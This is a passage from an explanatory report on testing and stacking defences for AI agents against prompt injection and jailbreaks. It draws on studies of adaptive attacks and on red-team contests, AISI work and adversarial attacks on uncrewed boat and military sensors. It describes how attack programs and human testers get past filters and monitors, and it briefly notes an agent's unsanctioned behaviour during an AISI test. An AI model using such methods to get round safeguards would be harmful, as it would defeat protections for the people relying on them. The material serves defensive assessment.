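The third question matters most to an organisation that uses the whole system. With the guard classifier removed, 47% of requests got past every one of the other six safeguards when each was attacked separately. When the program attacked all six together, it succeeded on 57%. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so the stack reduced successful attacks by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points that the separate tests suggested. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair let through fewer requests than its stronger safeguard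 did alone.

The guard classifier provided nearly all of the full stack's protection, but it ranged from very strong to mediocre depending on the attack. It let through only 3% of attempts by the first program, which recombined stock sentences and tried a median of 720 prompts per request. A second attack used a language model to rewrite the request based on the replies, with a median of only 24 prompts. It got past the guard 19% of the time, probably because the rewritten requests looked harmless.

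An assessor shouldn't multiply miss rates from different vendors' brochures. If one vendor tested its filter with stock jailbreaks and another used rewritten ones, the multiplied rate doesn't describe any attack that somebody could make.

### Shared difficulty or shared mechanism

Two judges might miss the same attack because it is hard for any layer to recognise, or because the judges work alike and share a blind spot. Buying a different kind of layer would help with a shared blind spot, but it might do no better on an attack that is hard for every layer.

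Both studies tried to separate the two causes, but each produced a wide range of estimates. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty. For Vicuna, Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71% or 83% of the correlation between safeguards to difficulty, depending on the method. For Llama 2, they attribute only 34% to it.

Nobody can observe difficulty directly, so Yang scores an attack as difficult for a pair of judges if many of the other layers miss it. If all four judges learned from similar text and share a weakness, an attack that exploits it will also fool the other two and count as difficult. The measure of difficulty then includes the effect of the shared weakness. When the rules were added to the layers used for scoring, the share attributed to difficulty fell from 54% to 32%, although the attacks and the two judges were the same.

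Alotaibi and Ahmed avoid part of this problem by scoring difficulty on the unprotected model. But they tested all their safeguards on the same model and used the same automated grader to judge whether each attack succeeded. Sharing either the model or the grader could also produce correlated results. To test whether the shared model is a cause, researchers would have to change the model and keep the safeguards the same.

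The earlier example with 21% hard attacks produces almost exactly the same joint miss rate as Yang's two judges, without any shared mechanism between the layers. The joint miss rate alone is therefore little help in explaining why attacks get past both layers. The wholesaler can still measure how many do without knowing the reason.

### False alarms accumulate

An attack has to get past every layer, but a single layer can stop an honest invoice. If n layers raise false alarms independently at rates f₁ to fₙ, the share of honest invoices that at least one of them stops is

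1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

If five filters each stop 2% of honest invoices, and their errors are independent, together they stop 9.6%. The wholesaler would have to check about 38 of its 400 weekly invoices by hand, compared with eight for one filter. If all five stopped the same invoices, the number would stay at eight. Overlap between filters therefore reduces false alarms, but it also lets more attacks through.

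Two layers can raise false alarms independently but still tend to miss the same things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports results for two detectors of machine-written text. Both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million human-written pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Their misses, however, had correlations of 0.27 and 0.18 on two sets of machine-written text.

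*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) simulates four layers of protection for an insurer's assistant. Together, the layers cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 40% to 6.0%, but they also block 4.9% of legitimate requests. These figures come from multiplying assumed rates, and according to the book, the calculation does not hold if the layers use the same family of models or are weak in the same language.

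Combined layers can also cause false alarms that none of them would cause alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts. Tested separately, each safeguard refused between 8% and 39% of the prompts, and 60% were refused by at least one. The combined system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. This is probably because some safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes what the other safeguards and the model respond to.

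They compare the 83% with the 81% that the formula gives for independent refusals. The 81% is too high, because Vicuna refuses 8% of these prompts with no safeguard and the formula counts those refusals seven times. Counting them once lowers the prediction to about 68%, so the assembled system does worse against the prediction than their comparison suggests. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, from a benchmark for excessive refusals, the assembled system refused 398.

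### Common causes across the four kinds of control

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is a single event that disables several safeguards at once. The standard measure, the beta factor, is the probability that when one safeguard fails, a common cause disables the others too.

At the wholesaler, one IT administrator can switch off the injection filter and also delete entries from the log of account changes. Suppose the filter and the weekly reading of the log each miss 5% of attacks independently, so that 0.25% get past both. If in 1% of attacks the fraudster also has the administrator's password and uses it to defeat both layers, the share that gets past both rises fivefold to about 1.25% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025). A third layer with the same 5% miss rate, controlled from the same account, would reduce this only to 1.01%. The rate will stay above 1% however many such layers the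 wholesaler adds, unless it limits what that account can do.

Sorting controls into people, policy, process and technology can hide these connections, because the controls that fail together may be in different columns.

| Common cause | What fails together | How to separate the controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One administrator's account | The filter (technology) and the reading of the log (process) | Send a copy of the log to a system the administrator can't edit |
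| A supplier's phone number in a record the agent can edit | The phone-call rule (policy) and the clerk's judgement (people) | Keep the numbers in a list the agent can't edit |
| One model that runs the agent, checks its actions and summarises the log | Two technical controls and one process control | Use fixed rules for one of the checks |
| A Friday payment deadline | The clerk hurries, her manager waives the call and nobody reads the log | Let an unconfirmed payment wait for the next run |

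To find common causes, the assessor can list what each control in the table of attack paths depends on, such as an account, a supplier, a data source or a person's time. Any entry that appears twice needs a closer look. Dung and Mai did a similar, theoretical analysis of seven techniques meant to keep advanced AI systems safe. They considered seven ways the techniques could fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of them. One of these seven failures is an organisation's unwillingness to pay for safety, which could also undermine all four kinds of control at the wholesaler.

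### Whether people miss what machines miss

Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed included a human reviewer among the layers. No published study seems to have attacked a complete system and measured the correlation between its human and technical layers, although two have compared the errors people and machines make on the same material.

In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automated reviewer and the professional testers both missed the same 110 commands. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 100, so ρ is about 0.09. The highest ρ possible was 0.14, because the reviewer missed 11% of commands and the testers missed 86%, so the misses were further from independent than 0.09 suggests. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they helped least with the commands that the wholesaler would most need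 a person to catch.

In the other comparison, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026, *Can You Trust What You See?*) asked 136 members of the public and four AI models to tell real photographs of evidence, such as damaged goods, from AI-generated ones. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. Adding a person to a model would therefore bring more variety in errors than adding a second model. But on pictures from the best image generator, people were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and the models detected an average of 5.9% of the forgeries.

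In both comparisons, people and machines made their judgments separately. The wholesaler's clerk, however, knows that the filter has already checked each invoice, and automation bias may make her less careful, which would raise the correlation. A filter that highlighted suspicious details might lower it.

The wholesaler could also measure the overlap by running the clerk's planted test cases through the filter as fake invoices. The clerk has to judge even the cases the filter blocks, so that the two layers' results can be compared. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends including matching harmless cases and reporting each type of flaw separately, since two layers may fail independently on one type and together on another.

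This takes more cases than a small company can easily plant. If the true joint miss rate is 5.6%, a test with 20 fake invoices has a 32% chance of finding no joint misses. A test with 200 would find about 11 on average, compared with four if the layers were independent, but the clerk would soon notice that many fakes. Until it has enough results, the wholesaler should assume that the clerk misses everything the filter misses, and plan for 10% of attacks to get through.

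## Testing the whole system as an attacker would

The wholesaler can replace its assumed miss rates with measured ones by authorising testers to attack it. The testers try to steal its money with a hostile invoice and record how far each attempt gets and what stops it.

### Vulnerability assessments, penetration tests and red teams

In *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, Harguess and Ward (2025) distinguish three kinds of security test that differ in how closely they imitate a real attacker.

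| Test | What the testers do | Example at the wholesaler | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability assessment | List the components and look for known weaknesses, without exploiting them | They find an outdated PDF library | Whether anyone could use the weakness to steal money |
| Penetration test | Exploit weaknesses in a chosen part, usually on a copy of the system | They send hostile invoices to a copy of the agent | Whether the clerk would have stopped the fraud |
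| Red team exercise | Pursue an attacker's goal by any agreed route, often without warning the defenders | They try to get a payment sent to their own account, by email, phone or both | Whether a better team would have found another way |

It makes sense to do them in this order, because if a red team gets in through an outdated library, the wholesaler has paid specialists for something an automated scan would have found.

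### Rules and limits

Without permission, a red team exercise would be attempted fraud, so the wholesaler and the testers sign an agreement first. For the invoice agent it might say:

- The testers win if the payment software releases a payment to an account they chose. They use the dummy supplier from the recovery rehearsal.
- They get a mailbox belonging to the dummy supplier, so they don't have to break into a real supplier's.
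- The agent's vendor has agreed in writing, because the model runs on its computers.
- The head of accounts and the lead tester can each stop the exercise at any time.
- If the testers come across real suppliers' data or signs of a real intruder, they stop and report it.

Someone also has to check that the technical limits work, as the misconfigured evaluations of July 2026 showed. This is difficult even for specialists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of AISI's routine cyber tests. In October 2026 AISI described how it had changed the security of its evaluations and what work remained.

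### What the testers may know

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access into two levels. Testers with the higher level see the model's numerical scores as well as its answers, while those with the lower level see only the answers.

The wholesaler can't offer white-box access because it doesn't have the model's parameters, but it can give the testers the agent's instructions, the filter's scores and the logs. The testers need this information because they have perhaps two weeks, while a real fraudster has months to find it out by trial and error. Managers may object that a fraudster would start with none of it, but a former employee may already know the instructions.

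MELON, one of the defences Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action anyway. With a Llama model, an attacking program succeeded in 76% of cases when it knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when it knew the design. Keeping the design secret helped a little, but most attacks still succeeded.

### Running the attacks and recording each layer

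The testers start with known attacks on a copy of the system. This is quick, and any weakness it reveals is worth fixing before trying harder attacks. They then adapt the attacks by looking at what the filter and the agent did with each invoice, changing the invoice and trying again, by hand or with a program. They also need to show that their methods work on an unprotected copy, because otherwise failure against the protected system could mean that the attacks were weak.

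Over several weeks, the testers then add a few of the invoices that fooled the agent to the clerk's real queue. If the agreement allows it, a tester also phones her, under the conditions already described for testing staff.

Suppose the log looks like this at the end:

| Layer | Attacks that reached it | Stopped | Got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injection filter | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Agent | 60 | 48 | 12 |
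| Clerk | 3 of those 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Five-day wait and review of account changes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The testers never got their payment, but reporting only that would hide the fact that one fraud in three got past the clerk and a single remaining control prevented the loss. The log also doesn't show what the agent would have done with the 240 invoices the filter stopped. The testers can rerun those invoices with the filter off, so the wholesaler can work out how often both layers miss the same attack.

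After the exercise, the testers explain their methods to the people who build and defend the system. The vendor could then block the exact wording of the 12 invoices that fooled its agent, and the agent would pass the same test. So for the retest, the testers should write new invoices and keep some of the old ones secret from the vendor. They should also rerun honest invoices, in case the fix blocks those too.

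### Why fixed attack sets mislead

A fixed set of attacks takes little effort to run and gives every product the same test. But developers see the set, and may train on it or tune a filter until it blocks every attack in it. A real attacker chooses what to send after seeing the finished defence.

Nasr and colleagues measured the difference on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They mainly used a search program in which one language model rewrites an injection, a second scores the result, and the program keeps the most promising versions. The program had up to 800 tries per scenario. For some defences, they instead trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attempts that come closer to succeeding.

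The results in the table use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model unless otherwise noted. The fixed attack is the standard one in AgentDojo.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
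| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% |
| Meta-SecAlign (its own model) | Training on attacks | 5%; 2% in the original claim | 96% |
| StruQ (its own model) | Training on attacks | – | Every case tested |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Training on attacks | – | 100% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | An optimised instruction to the model | – | 96% to 98% |
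| Data Sentinel (separate text tasks) | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Almost no missed attacks in the original claim | Every case tested |

PIGuard did best among the filters, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its harmless tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it can't be used to measure how well defences protect that model. The same was true of Claude Haiku 4.5 in Ma and colleagues' tests. The search program succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. These reductions are larger than Nasr and colleagues' general verdict on prompting defences would lead one to expect. But the program's results vary a lot between runs, and they believe a larger budget would break this model too.

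They left out CaMeL and similar designs because, in most of their scenarios, the attacks could not have changed a plan made in advance. Their results therefore cover only defences that rely on a model recognising or resisting an attack, and don't show that enforced permissions fail.

### What researchers have found since

Work published in 2026 mostly confirms this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen model and recorded the success rate of the most successful attack on each. These rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

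In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model protected in nine ways. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each answer before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Code can do this when it has been given the secret to look for. The wholesaler's equivalent is the payment software's hold on unconfirmed accounts.

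Less is known about how well rule-based checks on an agent's actions withstand a determined attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test protocol in which the attacker knows the rules and may also forge the labels that record where data came from, or persuade the user to approve an action. Ma and colleagues' results for CaMeL and Progent are encouraging, but their program only reworded the injections, which is less than this protocol requires.

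The strongest automated attack so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents work on the same injection, share notes and build on each other's best attempts. They tested four versions of Gemini and several open models on 100 invented tasks. The strongest attackers succeeded against even the most robust models, and attacks on every model became more successful as the attackers became more capable. If that trend continues, an unchanged defence could get weaker as attackers gain access to better models.

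The attacker's goal in these tasks was a random, harmless action, such as logging a health reading while the agent was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions so that a model could not pass just by recognising a dangerous one. The results therefore probably overstate how often the same models would make a fraudulent payment. The Gemini models also ran without Google's usual protections.

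### The contest with 1.8 million attempts

The largest published test of agents by human attackers was a contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings such as shopping and healthcare. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules. An automated system judged the attempts first, and human experts heard appeals.

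The contest's success rate depends on how it is measured. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%. Zou and colleagues also give a rate per user session, which is 12.7% overall, 5.7% when the attacker typed directly to the agent and 27.1% when the attack arrived in outside data. Every model broke its rules in every kind of behaviour the contest targeted, so the rate by that measure is 100%.

None of these figures measures the risk to the wholesaler. The 3.4% mixes experts with beginners, and strong models with weak ones. The organisers based payment partly on the number of successes, so anyone who found a working attack had a reason to reuse it. Participants immediately saw how the agent reacted, which the fraudster doesn't. The contest also had no clerk or waiting period. The rate doesn't show how many people will attack the wholesaler or how long they will keep trying.

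A smaller contest by Nasr and colleagues shows how misleading such a rate can be. Against one Gemini model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% with the PromptGuard filter on. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or they put in different amounts of effort.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which the agent also had to hide the attack from its user. Of 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. Attackers still beat Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted, so the 0.5% rate offers little reassurance to a company whose use of the agent resembles one of those.

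### What repetition and silence mean

Small chances add up over repeated attempts, as in the earlier example of 50 injected invoices. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

By the same arithmetic, a test with no successful attacks can't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent tries would produce at least one success 95% of the time, so if the testers get none, the wholesaler can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For n tries without a success, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tries.

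Together, these results mean that a system could pass a test of 300 hostile invoices without failing once and still give a fraudster who sends 100 a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Both calculations assume independent tries, and that assumption often fails:

- **The testers repeat themselves.** Suppose the 300 invoices are really 30 different texts sent ten times each, and the system treats every copy the same way. The testers have then made 30 tries, and the upper limit is 9.5%. For the same reason, a fraudster gains nothing by sending one failed text 100 times to a filter that always gives the same answer.
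- **The attacker learns.** In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, successes against several models began to climb faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because people had discovered an effective approach and were reusing it. A test that ended at 3,000 would have missed this.
- **Attacks share a template.** One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once an attacker has such a template, success on one system makes success on the next much more likely.
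- **The attack program is broken or stuck.** *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to test a defence with a program that learns from partial successes. For most of the models and defences it never got any, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper declines to count those runs as evidence of robustness, which is the right decision and an easy one to get wrong.

An attack that worked once may fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Testers should repeat an attack several times before reporting how reliable it is or that a fix has stopped it.

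### Who decides that an attack succeeded

At the wholesaler, a program can compare the account number in the payment record with the real one. Judging whether a chatbot's answer was harmful is more difficult, and researchers usually use another model to do it.

These graders make serious mistakes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four of them with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the job flagged 97% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were not harmful. The other three graders, all general-purpose language models, flagged 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful answers. Gao used small models and didn't tune their instructions, so better graders surely exist, but these four would have given very different attack success rates for the same answers.

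Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are correct. This works only if harmful answers are about as common in the new test as in Gao's, where they made up 45%. By his figures, the grader wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 1% and the grader's error rates stay the same. In 1,000 answers, it would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 158, for a reported success rate of 17%. Gao's correction would lower that only to 14%. When successes are rare, a person has to read the flagged answers.

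The choice of grader can also change which product looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that, according to a rule-based grader, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the figures were 64% and 36%.

An attacking program that gets its feedback from a grader will learn to do whatever the grader scores highly. Nasr and colleagues saw one earn high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited a habit of language models and revealed little about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand. Even AgentDojo's automatic checks, which look at what the agent did, were sometimes wrong, and human judges had to settle appeals in the contest Nasr and colleagues ran.

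### Budget, and people against programs

A test result means little unless readers know how much effort went into the attack. Nasr and colleagues' program typically needed 13 tries to find a working attack against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 against GPT-5 Mini defended by MELON. A test that stopped at 50 tries would have made the defended model look much safer than it was. Testers should report how many tries they made, how many hours people spent, which models they used to attack, and what they knew about the defences.

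People with limited budgets may also want to stop testing once the results settle down. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps an evaluation running where the results are uncertain and ends it where they are precise or stable enough. This is sensible for measuring a fixed rate, but it would be a risky way to decide when to end an attack, because a long run of failures looks stable even if the next attempt would succeed.

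Nasr and colleagues compared people with their search program on 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds took part and the program had one run per scenario. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

A year later, Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human testing may be nearing its limit on the most robust models. Part of their evidence is that fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from Dziemian and colleagues' contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But saved attacks have the weaknesses of any fixed set, and people testing the new models might find new attacks. Strong attacking programs are also hard to get, because most researchers don't release theirs for fear of misuse,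 and the one reproducible program that Kurakin and colleagues found had very little success. For now, the wholesaler would do best to hire people who also use programs.

### Choosing competent testers

Testing an AI agent takes knowledge of both computer security and machine learning. A firm with years of experience testing networks may never have tried a prompt injection. Until recently, buyers had no independent way to check whether a firm had the right expertise, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

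In August 2026 CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity companies, launched a standard called Security Testing of AI. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that the standard sets requirements for companies that test systems built on generative AI and language models, and that CREST assesses companies against those requirements. The standard is easy to confuse with an optional module that CREST announced four weeks earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* explains that the July module covers testers who use AI in their own work. A company could therefore have the July accreditation and still know little about attacking an agent.

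The August standard is too new for anyone to know whether accredited companies find more weaknesses. Accreditation also belongs to the company rather than to individual testers, so the wholesaler should ask who will do the work and ask for an anonymised report from a similar job. The wholesaler can also plant a weakness in the copy of the system and see whether the testers find it.

### AISI's tests of safeguards

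AISI's red team tests the safeguards that developers put on their most capable models to prevent misuse. It looks for "universal jailbreaks". Davies, who leads the team, describes these in *State of Jailbreaks* as methods that reliably get harmful, accurate answers across the many requests a dangerous project would need. AISI measures how long its experts take to find one, which gives a better idea of how much effort an attack would take than a success rate does.

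They have found one in every system they have tested, but Davies reported in December 2025 that the time needed to do so had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Protection also varied within a model, where finding one took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for some other harmful requests. He attributes the gains to the work developers put into safeguards, because a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Dziemian and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship between ability and resistance in their contest.

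In the most recent published result, from May 2026, the team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking advice after about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. According to its review of the year, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks.

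These times are for a handful of experts who have attacked many such systems, and a newcomer would probably take longer. They also cover only jailbreaks by a user, so the wholesaler can't use them to estimate how long its agent would resist a hostile invoice. The hours may soon matter less, because a program can run day and night, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

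## Physical and military systems tested in the field

The wholesaler's testers can send 300 hostile invoices to a copy of the agent in an afternoon. Testing a robot boat or a drone requires a stretch of water or a firing range, a crew to keep people away, and suitable weather. Such tests are slow and expensive, so there is much less evidence on how well physical systems resist attack, even though their errors can kill people.

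### Attacks through objects and signals

An attacker may not need access to any computer to deceive a model that uses camera, radar or radio data. They can put a printed patch on a buoy, or position an object so that it gives a misleading radar return. Ships broadcast their identity, position and size by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The protocol is unsecured, so an attacker can broadcast the details of an oil tanker that doesn't exist.

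An attacker in the field has less control over what reaches the model than one who edits an image file. A 4K camera with a 60-degree field of view has about 64 pixels per degree. A patch one metre wide covers about 37 pixels at 100 metres and fewer than 4 at a kilometre, which is too few to show a fine pattern. Fog, spray and glare change the patch's colours, and a moving camera sees it from a different angle in each frame. An attack that works on every image file may therefore work only at short range in clear weather. That could still be enough if the boat decides whether to turn at short range.

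A wrong output from an AI system can move a vehicle or inform a strike. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a test in Kentucky in which four ground vehicles moved and detected simulated enemies on their own, while a human approved any firing. An attacker who deceived the detection software could send such vehicles the wrong way without anyone approving the move, and the person approving a shot would rely on the same software.

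That person may also have little time to decide. At the African Lion 2026 exercise in Morocco, an American officer told CBS News (2026) that an AI platform had helped his team make in three minutes a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A human approved the target in that drill. But people tend to check automated output too little even without a deadline, and three minutes leave little time to consult a second source.

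### Fusing three sensors on a boat

One defence is data fusion, which combines data from several sensors so that each can be checked against the others. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) tested it with data from the Bauza, an uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates off the south coast of England. The system helps a remote operator see what is around the boat.

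It works on recordings of the camera picture, the radar display and the AIS chart, which it puts together in a single image. Three object-detection models then examine the image, one for each kind of contact. Each model outputs what it found, where, and how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then makes three checks:

- whether another sensor reports the same object, where one should
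- whether the positions agree, after a calculation that converts a place on the radar display into a place in the camera picture
- whether other details agree, such as the ship's length in its AIS message and the size of its radar return

Each check adds a fixed amount δ to the confidence if the contact passes and subtracts it if the contact fails:

C_final = C₀ ± δ₁ ± δ₂ ± δ₃, kept between 0 and 1

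Walter and colleagues give 0.3 as an example of such an adjustment. If all three adjustments were 0.3, a false tanker's confidence score would drop from 0.74 to zero if it failed every check, and to 0.44 if it failed two and passed one. The system keeps the contact, displays the new score and leaves the decision to the operator or to other software.

The attacks were all designed to make the models detect things that weren't there. In the first, a search program altered the pixels to create false AIS and radar contacts, using only the models' confidence scores as feedback. The second targeted the camera model with patches calculated using full knowledge of its parameters. The third inserted one, three or five false AIS or radar contacts. The table shows the average confidence, which should be high for real contacts and low for false ones. The last column shows how much fusion reduced the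 squared gap between the confidence and the truth, the measure behind the study's headline figures.

| Test | Average confidence without fusion | With fusion | Reduction in squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real contacts, no attack | 0.62 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Altered pixels, false AIS and radar contacts | 0.69 | 0.54 | 35% |
| Patch against the camera model | 0.50 | 0.00 | 100% |
| One spoofed contact | 0.71 | 0.00 | 100% |
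| Three spoofed contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 20% |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 | 29% |

The reduction of "up to 100%" for spoofing reported in the abstract applies only to a single false contact. With five false contacts, the operator would still see false ships with an average confidence of 0.64, slightly higher than the models gave real ships without fusion. Walter and colleagues suggest that more contacts give the checks more information. This fits the improvement from three contacts to five, but not the much better result for one. A more likely explanation is that false AIS and radar contacts sometimes appeared close enough together to confirm each other.

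The perfect scores are also partly a result of the scoring rule. A false contact that nothing else confirms can fail all three checks, and the deductions can then easily reduce its confidence to zero. The same could happen to a real boat with no AIS transmitter and a weak radar return. The spread of errors in the test without attacks implies that at least one real contact ended with a confidence of 0.23 or less, below the 0.3 normally required for the models to report a detection. On average, though, fusion raised the system's confidence in real contacts.

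Walter and colleagues compared fusion with simpler defences where these applied. Against altered pixels, ordinary JPEG compression did much better than fusion, cutting the squared error by 61%. The researchers object that its results varied more, that it helps only against this kind of attack, and that it could erase small distant boats. The last objection is plausible, but they do not report how many real boats compression would erase. Against patches, adversarial training cut the error by only 22%. Compression and fusion act at different points, so a boat could use both. The study recommends such combinations but does not test any.

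Hiding a real ship may be the greater danger for a boat trying to avoid collisions, but none of the measured attacks did this. Fusion could even help such an attack. If a patch made the camera model overlook a ship, the camera picture would not confirm the ship's radar contact, and the system could also lose confidence in that contact. The rule needs an exception for this case, such as always treating a strong radar return with caution.

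The boat collected its data at sea between 2022 and 2024, and the team ran demonstrations there, but the figures come from attacks on recorded images. They therefore don't show how well a printed patch works in spray or at 500 metres. They also measure confidence, not whether the boat would have changed course. Fusion took 0.28 seconds per image instead of 0.10, which is probably acceptable on a slow boat but less so on a fast drone.

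### What sharing a sensor or model would do

The three models in the maritime study are not fully separate, because they share the same design, YOLOv8, and take the same combined image as input. An attacker who can alter that image before it reaches the models can attack all three at one point, whereas an attacker at sea would have to deceive a camera, a radar and a radio receiver.

Walter and colleagues didn't vary the amount of sharing, so nobody can calculate from their results how much harm it does. The nearest evidence is that fusion cut the error by 100% when the attack reached only the camera model, and by 35% when it reached the AIS and radar models together. These attacks also differed in method, so sharing may explain only part of the gap.

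Under the scoring rule, sharing a camera could be worse than using no fusion. Suppose a cheaper system used two models that read the same camera and treated their agreement as confirmation. A patch that fooled both models would make each detect a false ship in the same place, so the ship would pass the first two checks. With δ at 0.3, its confidence would rise from 0.5 to 1, even if the system skipped the third check. One model reading one camera without fusion would have left it at 0.5.

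Sharing a model is probably less damaging than sharing a sensor, as long as each copy takes a different input. A backdoor in the shared model would still need its trigger to appear in both the camera picture and the radar display. An assessor can measure the difference by attacking each sensor separately, then attacking every point that feeds more than one model, and comparing the results. Some shared points are easy to overlook, such as the boat's own satellite position. If someone falsifies it, real ships' AIS positions may no longer match their radar returns, and the system may lower its confidence in all of them.

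### DARPA's SABER programme

Recorded images can't replace tests on moving vehicles. *SABER* describes a programme to fill this gap, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It says that researchers typically test attacks under "relatively pristine control", that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that laboratory researchers usually have access to the model's inner workings, which a real enemy may lack.

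The SABER programme is building a red team to attack two existing systems in the conditions where soldiers would use them. Bastian (2025), the army officer who manages the programme, describes this work in the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Drive itself across country to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
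| Sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar and a vegetation index | Optical, possibly thermal |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In any direction |
| Measure of a successful attack | Lower average speed | More failed missions |

The red team combines physical objects, adversarial AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, such as jamming. According to Bastian, no earlier work had combined all four. The combination matters for the drone because an attacker could jam the link to its operator and then manipulate the camera's input. The drone's builders are adding autonomy so that it can continue its mission without the link, but it then depends on its own software to perceive its surroundings, with no operator to notice a deception.

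Bastian lists eight places to attack, from the environment where the army collects training data to the camera on the finished vehicle. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) counts only effects on the AI, so it includes hacking a sensor to corrupt its images but excludes cyberattacks on the other side's command posts. An enemy would use whichever worked, so even a good SABER result would cover only some of the ways to stop the vehicle.

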